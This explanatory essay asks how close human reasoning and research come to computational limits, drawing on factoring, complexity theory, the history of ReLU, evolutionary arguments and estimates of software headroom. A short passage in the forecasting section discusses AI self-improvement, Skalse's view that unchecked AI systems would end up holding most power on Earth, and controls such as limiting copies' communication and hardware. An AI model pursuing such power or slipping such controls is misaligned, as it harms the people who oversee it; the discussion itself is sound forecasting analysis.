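# How close human reasoning and research come to what is computationally possible

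## The question and the two kinds of limit

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend in part on how much better than humans a system could reason. People overlook ideas for decades, hold few things in mind at once and leave many mathematical problems open. A system without those faults might do far better, but it might not, because some problems are hard for anything that computes, and failing to solve one of them isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Computer science, psychology and, more recently, the record of AI systems each help to show which kind of limit applies in mathematics, programming and scientific research.

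The disagreement was sharp in the comments on *How Smart Are Humans?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that AI safety researcher Joar Skalse labelled "free speculation". Skalse doubted that people are vastly more intelligent than other primates. He suggested that language might explain most of the human lead, in which case AI might end up as a genius but not a god. One commenter answered that mathematics and programming are too new for evolution to have adapted anyone to them, and that human performance at them is "abysmal, even for top humans, and for AI research as a field". The commenter's main example was ReLU, a simple function used in neural networks, which the field ignored for about a decade after a paper in *Nature* pointed out its merits.

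"Abysmal, compared to what?" Skalse replied. He granted that people do badly compared with what is possible given the information they have, which includes everything the published record already implied. But he thought this was little evidence of how they do compared with what is computationally possible. Suppose that the best explanation of some data is the simplest one that fits. If "simplest" means the shortest computer program that outputs the data, no general procedure can find it, and Skalse held that less demanding definitions still require an exponential amount of computation. Any mind with a lot of data must therefore model most of it crudely and use rules of thumb to decide what to examine more closely. Skalse expected that even an AI system at the limit of its abilities would often miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

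The reply is good, but it only moves the burden of proof. A ten-year delay could occur because the search was hard or because the field searched badly.

### The factoring example

A schoolchild can work out that the prime factors of 15 are 3 and 5. Factoring is much harder when the two primes have about 308 digits each. Their product has some 617 digits, the size of a common key in RSA, an encryption system that protects much of the internet. Every whole number has exactly one set of prime factors, so the product still contains all the information needed to find them. Trying every number up to the square root is sure to work, but there are about 10^308 of them. A machine that tried a billion billion per second would need around 10^290 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

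The information-theoretic limit on a task is the best result that the available data permit with unlimited computation. For factoring, that limit is perfect accuracy on numbers of any size. The computational limit is the best result that any method can reach with stated amounts of time, memory and energy. Nobody has publicly shown a classical method that can factor a 617-digit product with the resources available on Earth. Shor's algorithm would factor efficiently on a large quantum computer, but no such machine exists yet (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026).

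The best general-purpose classical factoring method is the number field sieve, and the computation it needs grows very quickly with the size of the number. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* reports that a 260-digit number was factored in September 2026. Newsroom America describes a September factorisation of a 270-digit number, in which an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to coordinate computing capacity and found no new algorithm. Both numbers are far shorter than 617 digits.

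The word "publicly" matters too, because the safe claim is that no one has published an efficient classical way to factor. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reported that the Anthropic paper many people had been waiting for did not concern RSA. In a joint statement that December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems and are withholding the methods.

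Even in factoring, a much-studied problem, what people can do, what they can prove and what is possible all differ. Mathematicians write factoring times as L[a, c], which means e raised to the power c·(ln N)^a·(ln ln N)^(1−a), where N is the number to factor and smaller terms are ignored. At a = 0 the time grows as a power of the number of digits, and at a = 1 it grows exponentially. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved that one randomised method has an expected time of L[1/2, 1]. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google published a claimed improvement to L[1/3, 105] in November 2026, produced by an AI system called Cogentic. Because the constant 105 is so large, the new guarantee would beat the old one only for numbers of roughly 18 trillion digits or more, again ignoring smaller terms. The number field sieve also seems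 to run at a = 1/3, but its analysis rests on unproved assumptions.

None of these figures is a lower bound. The 1992 theorem guaranteed that factoring could be done within a certain time, but left open how much faster another method might be. We know as little, or less, about the limits of most other intellectual tasks. A method that beats people on the same budget proves that they were below the limit, but failing to find such a method proves little.

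### P, NP and the gap between checking and finding

Finding the factors of a large number seems very hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Computer scientists study this kind of asymmetry using two classes of problems, P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that even in the worst case, its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that whatever is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

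Factoring, phrased as a yes-or-no question ("does this number have a factor below k?"), is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. It is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, which asks whether some round trip through a list of places is shorter than a given length.

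Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one large case. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could confirm the length by adding up the legs, but it was much harder to determine whether a shorter tour existed. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's could be improved by at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. Only in May 2004 did they prove that his tour was the shortest possible, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer of the time. For fourteen months, nobody could know that his answer was already optimal. Other human work may also be optimal without anyone knowing it, because no one is going to use 85 processor-years to prove it.

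Skalse leaned on this theory a little too heavily. He wrote that a solver for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, must take exponential time in the worst case unless P = NP. But P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial time, and there are plenty of growth rates in between, the number field sieve's among them. (His remark about the simplest explanation needs the same caution, since the usual logical-circuit version of that problem is also in NP.)

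The stronger assumption is called the exponential-time hypothesis, and researchers built on it for a quarter of a century until OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had not verified the proof but thought it safe to give the hypothesis up. A supposed computational limit can therefore turn out to be wrong if its only support was that nobody had found a better algorithm. P versus NP remains open, because the proofs published in November 2026 separate only VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Still, Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

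### Whose performance, and on what budget

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take too long to run, because "polynomial time" describes only how the number of steps grows with the input. ilsoftware.it gives the example of a hypothetical factoring method that takes n^10 steps, where n is the length of the number in bits. The method would count as efficient in theory, but for a 2,048-bit RSA key it would need about 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or 41 million years at a billion billion steps per second. Conversely, a problem that is hard in theory can have instances that are solvable in practice. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, but researchers have found the shortest tour of Sweden.

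A computational limit means little without a stated budget of time, memory, energy and data. The headroom, which is the gap between human performance on a task and the computational limit for that task, can range from enormous to nothing depending on the budget. For example, a laptop can split a 40-digit product into its primes in seconds, which no one can do in their head. The headroom in factoring is vast if the budget is the laptop's billions of steps per second, but there may be hardly any with only the few thousand steps a person can manage in an afternoon without paper, because no method can do much in so few steps.

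Budgets have several parts, so usually no single method is best. A method is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it on one resource or result without losing on another. A program that finds a very good tour in a day and a program that takes 85 processor-years but also proves its tour optimal could both be Pareto-optimal, because the first is faster and the second provides a proof. Skalse suggested that the human brain might be Pareto-optimal for most relevant cognitive tasks, "within some small-ish polynomial factor".

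A small polynomial factor can make a large practical difference. Sorting a million records by comparing every pair takes around 10^12 steps (n²), while a good sorting method needs about 2 × 10^7 (n log n). The ratio between them is smaller than n, so it counts as a small polynomial factor, but the good method is still about 50,000 times faster. A brain could therefore be near-optimal in Skalse's sense and an engineer could still improve on it greatly.

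The answer also depends on whether we are judging one person, a person with tools, or a research community, because they have different resources and fail in different ways. The commenter who said "abysmal" was talking about both top researchers and AI research as a field, and also suggested that better tools might improve those same researchers. ReLU counts against the community, since someone had already thought of it and published it. Helsgaun's tour is an achievement of a person with a computer.

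Forecasting research shows how easily individual and group performance can be confused. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports results from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in predicting world events. On an error scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the best individual forecasters scored 0.25 after the first year and the other participants scored 0.37. The project's best formulas for pooling many people's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 86% of daily forecasts. Because the 86% figure measures pooled forecasts, it would be odd to cite it as evidence of how well one person thinks. Some of the disagreement over "human level" in AI involves the same confusion. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems more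 capable than large organisations of people, a much higher standard than outperforming any one of their employees.

### Why forecasters care

The commenter and Skalse were arguing about self-improvement, the prospect that an AI system good at AI research builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. With a fixed stock of chips, data and energy, every gain has to come from better methods, and the gains end once those methods are Pareto-optimal. Skalse concluded that strong, sustained self-improvement requires both the first human-level AI systems and the human brain to be far from Pareto-optimal. If the early systems waste resources and the brain does not, software can improve easily until it reaches about the brain's efficiency, and then it stalls. If the early systems are already near the limit, further growth depends on chips, data and energy, which companies and governments can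 count and to some extent control.

Forecasts of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, depend on how much algorithms can still improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or a factor of 10 billion if the trend lasts a decade. Better algorithms would contribute a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, over that decade. Anyone who extends the trend that far is therefore assuming that today's AI methods need at least 59,000 times more computation than the best possible ones. Without better algorithms, hardware and spending would still multiply effective compute by about 550,000 over the decade, but that is far less than 10 billion.

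Self-improvement could steepen the curve. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, its growth rate rises as it improves. In the simplest equations for this, such as growth in proportion to the square of the quantity, the quantity reaches infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any real curve into an S long before then, but say the point where this starts is unknown. A limited supply of better methods could be one cause, and it is unclear whether AI systems with great mathematical ability will find those methods any faster. After Anthropic announced in November 2026 that one of its mathematicians had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* said that faster AI progress might follow, but that nobody knows.

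Skalse conceded more than once that AI could be powerful even if reasoning methods had little room for improvement. Developers can run an AI system faster, copy it, restore it from a saved state and give it more memory and data than any person has. He thought that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth in every plausible scenario, but that the change might look more like a sudden jump in economic growth than a leap to godlike intelligence.

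Other commenters thought this distinction mattered little. One argued that a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors is already a god. Another saw no real difference between overseeing a single brilliant system and overseeing many ordinary ones that are collectively brilliant. Skalse broadly agreed but maintained that the details differ. With many copies, people can decide whether the copies may communicate and can limit their hardware. These options matter to anyone designing controls, but they offer little reassurance about the eventual outcome if nobody uses them.

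There are three main answers to "compared to what?". The first is that people are far below the computational limit at mathematics, programming and research, so better methods alone could take AI well past them with the same resources. The second is that brains already use methods close to the best available, so AI will have to outdo people mainly by using more chips, data and energy. The third is that on many tasks even unlimited intelligence could do only slightly better than people, because noise and missing data limit how well anyone can do. These answers conflict only when applied to the same task. A person could consistently believe the first about programming, the second about vision and the third about predicting the weather a month ahead.

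## The case that human performance is far below what can be computed

The evidence that people perform far below the computational limit is mostly indirect. The forum commenter's main example is ReLU.

### How long ReLU waited

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed rule, called an activation function, to the total. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is about the simplest useful activation function. It replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged, which can be written as f(x) = max(0, x). For decades most researchers instead used S-shaped curves, either the logistic sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose output lies between −1 and 1.

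The choice of activation function affects how well a network learns. Backpropagation, the usual training method, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each weight. At every layer it multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers the slopes alone can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so multiplying by it leaves the signal unchanged.

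The function dates back to at least 1941, when Alston Householder used it in a mathematical model of nerve fibres. *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (2022) places its origin somewhere between a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt and a 1968 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima, while *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits Fukushima. His 1980 neocognitron, an ancestor of modern image-recognition networks, already had several layers, and his paper on it includes a plot of the function. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), neuroscientists were using the function by 1995.

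In *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit*, published in *Nature* in June 2000, Richard Hahnloser and colleagues described an electronic circuit that imitated feedback in the brain's cortex. It had 16 excitatory artificial neurons and an inhibitory one that limited their activity. When the team stimulated two neurons at once, the circuit responded to one stimulus and suppressed the other. MIT News' *Electronic circuit mimics the brain* compares this to a frog choosing which of two flies to strike at. Rectification was built into the hardware, because each excitatory neuron could output only a positive current or none.

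This paper analysed how a network with rectification settles on a set of active neurons, but the circuit did not learn and the paper offered no method for training one. The commenter in *How Smart Are Humans?* was therefore generous in saying it explained that ReLU produces "semantically meaningful sparseness", meaning that only a few relevant units are active at a time. Someone trying to classify photographs in 2001 would have had to guess that a result about cortical feedback might help.

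Machine-learning researchers returned to the function in 2009, when Kevin Jarrett and colleagues found that some form of rectification was critical for object recognition in their networks. Nair and Hinton (2010) reported in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that rectified units learned better features than on-off units for recognising objects and comparing faces. Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal came to rectifiers partly by luck. Bengio recalled, in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, that one of his students was working with neuroscientists and that the group tried rectifiers because they were more biologically plausible.

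The Montreal group's paper gives a good idea of what the field had been missing. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers (two for NORB) on four sets of images and counted the errors on new ones:

| Images | Training examples | Error with tanh | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.43% |
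| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.86% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 81.9 million | 36.46% | 32.64% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 233,172 | 19.29% | 16.40% |

Without pre-training, an extra stage in which each layer first learns from unlabelled data, ReLU networks made 143 mistakes on 10,000 images of digits, compared with 157 for tanh networks. With pre-training, tanh was very slightly better. Researchers had treated pre-training as a breakthrough since 2006, so the more important result was that ReLU networks did about as well without it as with it on the two larger datasets.

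Adoption of ReLU then took a few more years. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that won that year's main image-recognition contest, reported that ReLU networks trained several times faster, as quoted in Fleuret's *Rectifiers*. In speech recognition, *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues, 2013) still described the logistic function as typical. *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) called ReLU "emerging work" while reporting gains on 300 hours of telephone conversations. By 2015, a review in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton named it the most popular activation function.

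### Was that a bad search?

The commenter's view that the discovery was "really due in early 1970-s" looks like hindsight. Backpropagation became widely known among neural-network researchers only after 1986, and until people used it to train deep networks, they did not face the shrinking error signal that ReLU addresses. The late 1980s are a fairer starting date, which still makes the discovery about twenty years late.

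Researchers also had a good reason to avoid ReLU. A unit that outputs zero passes no error signal backwards, so many units seemed likely to stop learning. Glorot and colleagues tested this concern by comparing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version that never quite reaches zero, and found that ReLU's hard zeros did no harm and might even help. How much worse the older functions performed also depended on which one people used. Agarap's *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (2018, revised April 2026) compared ReLU, sigmoid and tanh over ten randomised trials. Deep image networks with the sigmoid did no better than chance, but tanh networks trained reliably, and tanh beat ReLU at reconstructing images.

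Missing hardware and data also explain part of the delay, since large datasets and fast graphics processors made deep networks worth training. But they don't explain all of it, because swapping one activation function for another means changing only a line or two of code, and the digit dataset in the table dates from 1998. Anyone who had systematically tried the functions already in the literature would have found ReLU early. A few afternoons of experiments could have ended the delay, so I don't think it is much evidence that finding ReLU was computationally hard.

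ReLU is only one of several good choices, though. Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, and one of them, a smooth curve called GELU, introduced in 2016, became the default in the language model BERT and many of its successors. In 2000, nobody could have told from a list of candidate functions which ones would matter.

### Other ideas that science found late

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a systematic way to look for ideas that researchers had missed. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he connected two medical literatures that rarely cited each other. One reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported unusually viscous blood and clumping platelets in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and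 toes constrict in the cold. Swanson therefore suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in people whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness.

Swanson's method was to find one group of papers that connects A to B and another that connects B to C, then check whether anyone had connected A to C. In 1988 he used it to link magnesium deficiency to migraine. The fish oil case is better evidence than ReLU in one respect, because he made the prediction without hindsight, before anyone ran the trial. It also shows that some overlooked ideas take little effort to find, since Swanson had no medical training and used library searches.

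Citation studies give a rough idea of how often recognition comes late. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, found that only about one in 10,000 papers from 1980 was ignored by other scientists for years and then heavily cited. But *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), by Qing Ke and colleagues, scored 22 million papers by how long they went with few citations, and how few they had, before their citations rose. The scores formed a continuous range with no natural boundary between "sleeping beauties" and normal papers, so the count depends heavily on the chosen cutoff.

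Neither study measures wasted opportunity directly. One of Ke's examples is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, whose citations rose sharply in the 2000s. Physicists needed the recipe only after they had isolated graphene, so ignoring it in 1970 was not bad reasoning. But citation counts also miss good ideas that nobody has noticed yet, because these look the same in the data as worthless ones.

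A great many neglected ideas are worthless, which supports Skalse's reply that an optimal reasoner with finite resources would also overlook things. The strength of this reply depends on how rare the valuable ideas are. Suppose that one neglected idea in 1,000 is as valuable as ReLU and that a researcher needs a week to test each. Finding one would take about 20 researcher-years. A large field could easily spare that, so failing to search would be poor judgement. If the rate were one in a million, finding one would take 20,000 researcher-years, and ignoring the neglected ideas might well be the best policy. These numbers are invented, but we need a comparison like this before we can count a missed idea as evidence of room for improvement.

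The commenter's other example was AutoML, the automated design of machine-learning systems, which they said had too many promising methods for any person to think about effectively. They proposed that an AI could make large gains by trying ideas from ignored papers. That may be right, but an AI that read every paper would have an advantage even if it reasoned exactly as researchers do, because it would have read far more than any of them. Late discoveries are therefore strong evidence that research communities miss easy improvements, but weaker evidence that a better method could do much more with one person's time and memory.

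### The timing of civilisation

A second argument starts from evolution. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. He argued that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it. If a slightly less intelligent ancestor could have started such a civilisation, it would have done so before we evolved.

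Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* supports the argument with a timeline of brain evolution. Evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of chimpanzees, then about 5 million more to produce human brains, with only minor changes in structure. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, or some 480 generations of 25 years each, which is too little time for evolution to have made brains much better. People today should therefore be close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and it would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum that physics allows.

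In the forum discussion *How Smart Are Humans?*, one participant applied the same reasoning to language, arguing that humans must have a primitive form of whatever gave them their lead, since a better form would have brought them to power earlier. Teaching a student everything an expert knows takes years and often fails, while a computer can copy a trained system exactly. Skalse agreed, despite his doubts about human intelligence as such.

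"Almost immediately" needs qualifying, because humans with broadly modern anatomy have existed for around 300,000 years and nobody farmed for some 96% of that time. People in several parts of the world then began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This looks more like the effect of a warmer, steadier climate and accumulated know-how than of brains crossing a threshold. A weaker form of the argument still works, because 300,000 years is short compared with 5 million, but we can no longer conclude from it that people are right at the minimum.

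Even the original version doesn't show how far away the maximum is. It identifies only a minimum, and the rest of the argument assumes that the maximum is unlikely to be the same. The two could still be quite close. For example, if language was the key step, and a mind with language can already learn most of what any mind can learn, later improvements might bring speed and reliability but no leap comparable to the one from chimpanzees to people. The section "The case that human brains are already near the best available methods" covers the separate question of whether evolution tends to produce near-optimal designs.

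The claim that mathematics and programming are too new for evolution to have shaped brains for them is better supported. People have been writing for about 5,000 years and programming electronic computers only since the 1940s. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* compares a person doing sums to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. Her calculator performs only a few operations per second, although the computer running it performs billions.

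A rough calculation shows how large such a loss can be. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match everything a human brain does. By that estimate, someone who takes ten seconds to multiply 47 by 86 uses the equivalent of 10^16 operations on a problem that needs four single-digit multiplications and a few additions. Most of the brain is busy with other things during those ten seconds, but even if only a millionth of it worked on the multiplication, it would use around a billion times more operations than the problem needs. The headroom in arithmetic is therefore enormous when measured by what the neurons do, even though, as we saw earlier, a person limited to a few thousand conscious steps may have almost no headroom in factoring.

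It is uncertain how far this applies to research. Mathematicians spend little time multiplying. They picture shapes, follow analogies and notice when an argument feels wrong, and these activities may draw on vision, language and social reasoning, which are much older than arithmetic. People may therefore be closer to optimal at proving theorems than at long multiplication. Still, given the recency argument, anyone who thinks that brains are near-optimal at programming needs to explain how they became so without evolution ever having selected for it.

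### Differences between people

Human brains differ far less from one another than from the brains of other animals, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several examples. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Programmers may also differ by a factor of ten, although this is disputed. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, about a third of entrants scored nothing while one scored 100. The argument is that if such small physical differences produce such large differences in performance, a few more changes in the same direction could take a mind well past the best people.

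AI Impacts drew almost no conclusion of this kind. Every generation acquires new mutations, most of those with an effect are harmful, and natural selection removes them only gradually. A population will therefore always contain brains with varying amounts of damage, whether or not the underlying design would be easy to improve. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow one with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to repair. An engineer would learn nothing from the repair about how to design a faster rocket car, because the broken one already contains nearly all of the design work.

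On this reading, Einstein had an unusually undamaged copy of the standard human brain, and people vary mostly in how far they fall below the best that design allows. Even the best people may fall short of that limit, because everybody carries some harmful genetic variants, and a brain without them could be better than any that has ever existed. Slate Star Codex cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average, with IQs well over 1,000.

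A figure like that comes from assuming that intelligence depends on N genetic variants, that each is present or absent with equal chance, and that each adds the same amount a. The average person has N/2 of the variants, and the standard deviation of intelligence is a√N/2. Someone with all N is aN/2 above average, which is √N standard deviations, or 100 standard deviations if there are 10,000 variants. The weakest assumption is that the effects keep adding up. Breeders have pushed some traits of farm animals far outside their original range, but nobody has observed a human brain even 10 standard deviations above the mean. Long before 100, the variants might interfere with each other, or the brain might run into limits of energy and space.

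The evidence that harmful mutations are the main cause is also mixed. Riccardo Marioni and colleagues reported in 2014 that the total number of rare protein-changing variants a person carried did not predict cognitive ability in childhood or old age. Their definition of rare may have been too broad to isolate the most damaging variants.

Shockley explained the laboratory figures by listing eight things a researcher must do to publish a paper, from choosing a good problem to making the final corrections. He pointed out that success depends on the product of the researcher's abilities at all eight. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each would be about 25 times as productive (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6), so small differences in each skill can produce a tenfold gap in output. The same multiplication would apply to an AI system that was only modestly better than people at every stage of research.

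Variation between people sets a minimum on most people's headroom. A top programmer's brain uses about the same energy as anyone else's, so if she really produces ten times as much in the same hours, the average programmer produces at most a tenth of what is possible with that energy. Some of that gap will be due to training, motivation and luck in choosing projects. Comparisons with other people set no such minimum for the best programmer, whose headroom matters most to forecasters.

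### Forethought's estimate

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that better software alone could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published the paper in February 2025 as a "rough research note", and the three researchers said they were less confident than usual in its methods.

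The calculation first compares how much computation a person and an AI need to learn. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), which is roughly Carlsmith's 10^15 per second for 30 years. For the AI, the calculation uses GPT-6, which did not yet exist. It assumes that GPT-6 would need about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2, for a total of 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be 10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5 times less efficient at learning than a person. The calculation then adds 4 to 12 orders of magnitude to these 5 for the ways in which learning could be better than in a human lifetime, giving a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

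The first 5 orders of magnitude measure how far AI training falls short of the brain, so they would exist even if the brain were perfect. Only the other 4 to 12 concern the room for improvement over humans.

The first 5 orders of magnitude are also the less certain part. The 10^29 was a projection, and estimates for actual training runs published later in 2025 were much lower. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks such runs, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using that figure shrinks the first part from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7 and the total range to roughly 7 to 15. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, which could move the result by another two orders in either direction. The comparison also makes sense only between learners of similar ability. The same subtraction would make GPT-2, trained with about 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times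 more efficient than a person, even though it could barely write a coherent page.

Davidson and colleagues took the range of 4 to 12 from a then-unpublished estimate by Davidson, and gave several reasons for it. Some concern data: people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain is "severely undertrained", meaning that it has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can put to good use. These are real inefficiencies, but an improvement counts as headroom here only if it comes from the same data. Better teaching material is an extra resource, so a person who learns more from it has not switched to a better method of learning.

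The other reasons concern the brain's algorithms. Brains have to grow from cells and run on little energy, people have to coordinate through language, people vary a lot in ability, and evolution is a blind search that is unlikely to have found the best design. The last two reasons repeat the arguments from variation and evolution, so Forethought's numerical estimate is not fully independent of them.

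The range runs from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, and the high end is a much stronger claim than the low end. A learner 10^4 times more efficient than a person could acquire what a 30-year-old knows with 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours of brain activity at Carlsmith's rate. That is at least imaginable with ideal teaching material and no need for sleep, play or repetition. A learner 10^12 times more efficient would need only 10^12 FLOP for the same knowledge, or a thousandth of a second of brain activity. The factor may not apply evenly at every scale, and the note gives no worked example at either end. The histories of ReLU, fish oil and human evolution don't come close to supporting a factor of 10^12.

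## The case that human brains are already near the best available methods

People who call the brain near-optimal can mean different things. Skalse's hypothesis is that no other way of learning and reasoning would do much better given the same data, memory and number of steps. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and AI, argues from physics that no conventional hardware could do the brain's computing with much less energy. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. A brain could meet any one of these standards and fail the other two, but people in forum debates often use evidence for one to support another.

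### What a "polynomial factor" allows

Skalse started from the idea that extracting knowledge from data and planning each require some minimum amount of computation. The usual evidence that brains use far more than this minimum is the gap between people and other animals. If a change of method produced that gap with similar amounts of data and similar numbers of connections, further changes might produce another as large. In *How Smart Are Humans?* Skalse argued that language could explain most of the gap, so it may tell us little about methods. This removes one reason to think that brains are inefficient, but it doesn't measure how efficient they are, which Skalse said nobody knows.

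Skalse guessed that the brain is Pareto-optimal for most relevant tasks, to within a "small-ish" polynomial factor. If the best possible method takes T steps on an input of size n, a method within a polynomial factor of it takes at most n^k × T steps, for some fixed k. If n is 1,000, the factor is about 32 for k = 1/2, 1,000 for k = 1 and a million for k = 2. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, so for vision n might reasonably be a million, and then k = 2 would allow a factor of 10^12. That is as large as the top of Forethought's range for how much better than a person a learner could be, so the two positions are compatible unless "small-ish" rules out a factor of that size.

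Complexity theorists tend to ignore constant-factor speedups because they help so little on the hardest problems. If planning d moves ahead takes 2^d steps, a planner that is 1,000 times more efficient can look only about ten moves further. If a task takes n³ steps, the same improvement handles inputs ten times as large, and if it takes n steps, inputs 1,000 times as large. So a brain that is 1,000 times less efficient than the best method could do almost as well on some tasks and much worse on others.

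A factor of 1,000 would matter to a research laboratory because it would cut a year's computation to under nine hours, or let the laboratory run 1,000 AI researchers on the computing power needed for one. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that factor equals a little over six years of progress.

Testing the hypothesis directly would require knowing the minimum computation needed for learning or planning, and nobody has proved a useful minimum for either. Cannell's approach is attractive because physics does set some minimums.

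### Landauer's limit and the 20-watt brain

Cannell's main article on the subject is *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He reasoned that if the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, chips could improve by about that factor after they match the brain. At the 2022 pace, this would take perhaps two decades, or much less if AI sped up the work. If the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room to improve, and progress beyond human level should be slower.

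Rolf Landauer of IBM published this physical limit in 1961. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, so the cell goes from two possible states to one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings can't shrink. The number of possible states of the surroundings must therefore at least double, which requires heat to flow into them. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

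A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Signals cross its synapses, the junctions between neurons, roughly 10^14 times a second, so each crossing uses about 2 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 67 million times Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, as estimating that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum. He attributed the excess to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after every signal. The two figures would agree if each synaptic crossing did the work of erasing about 130 bits.

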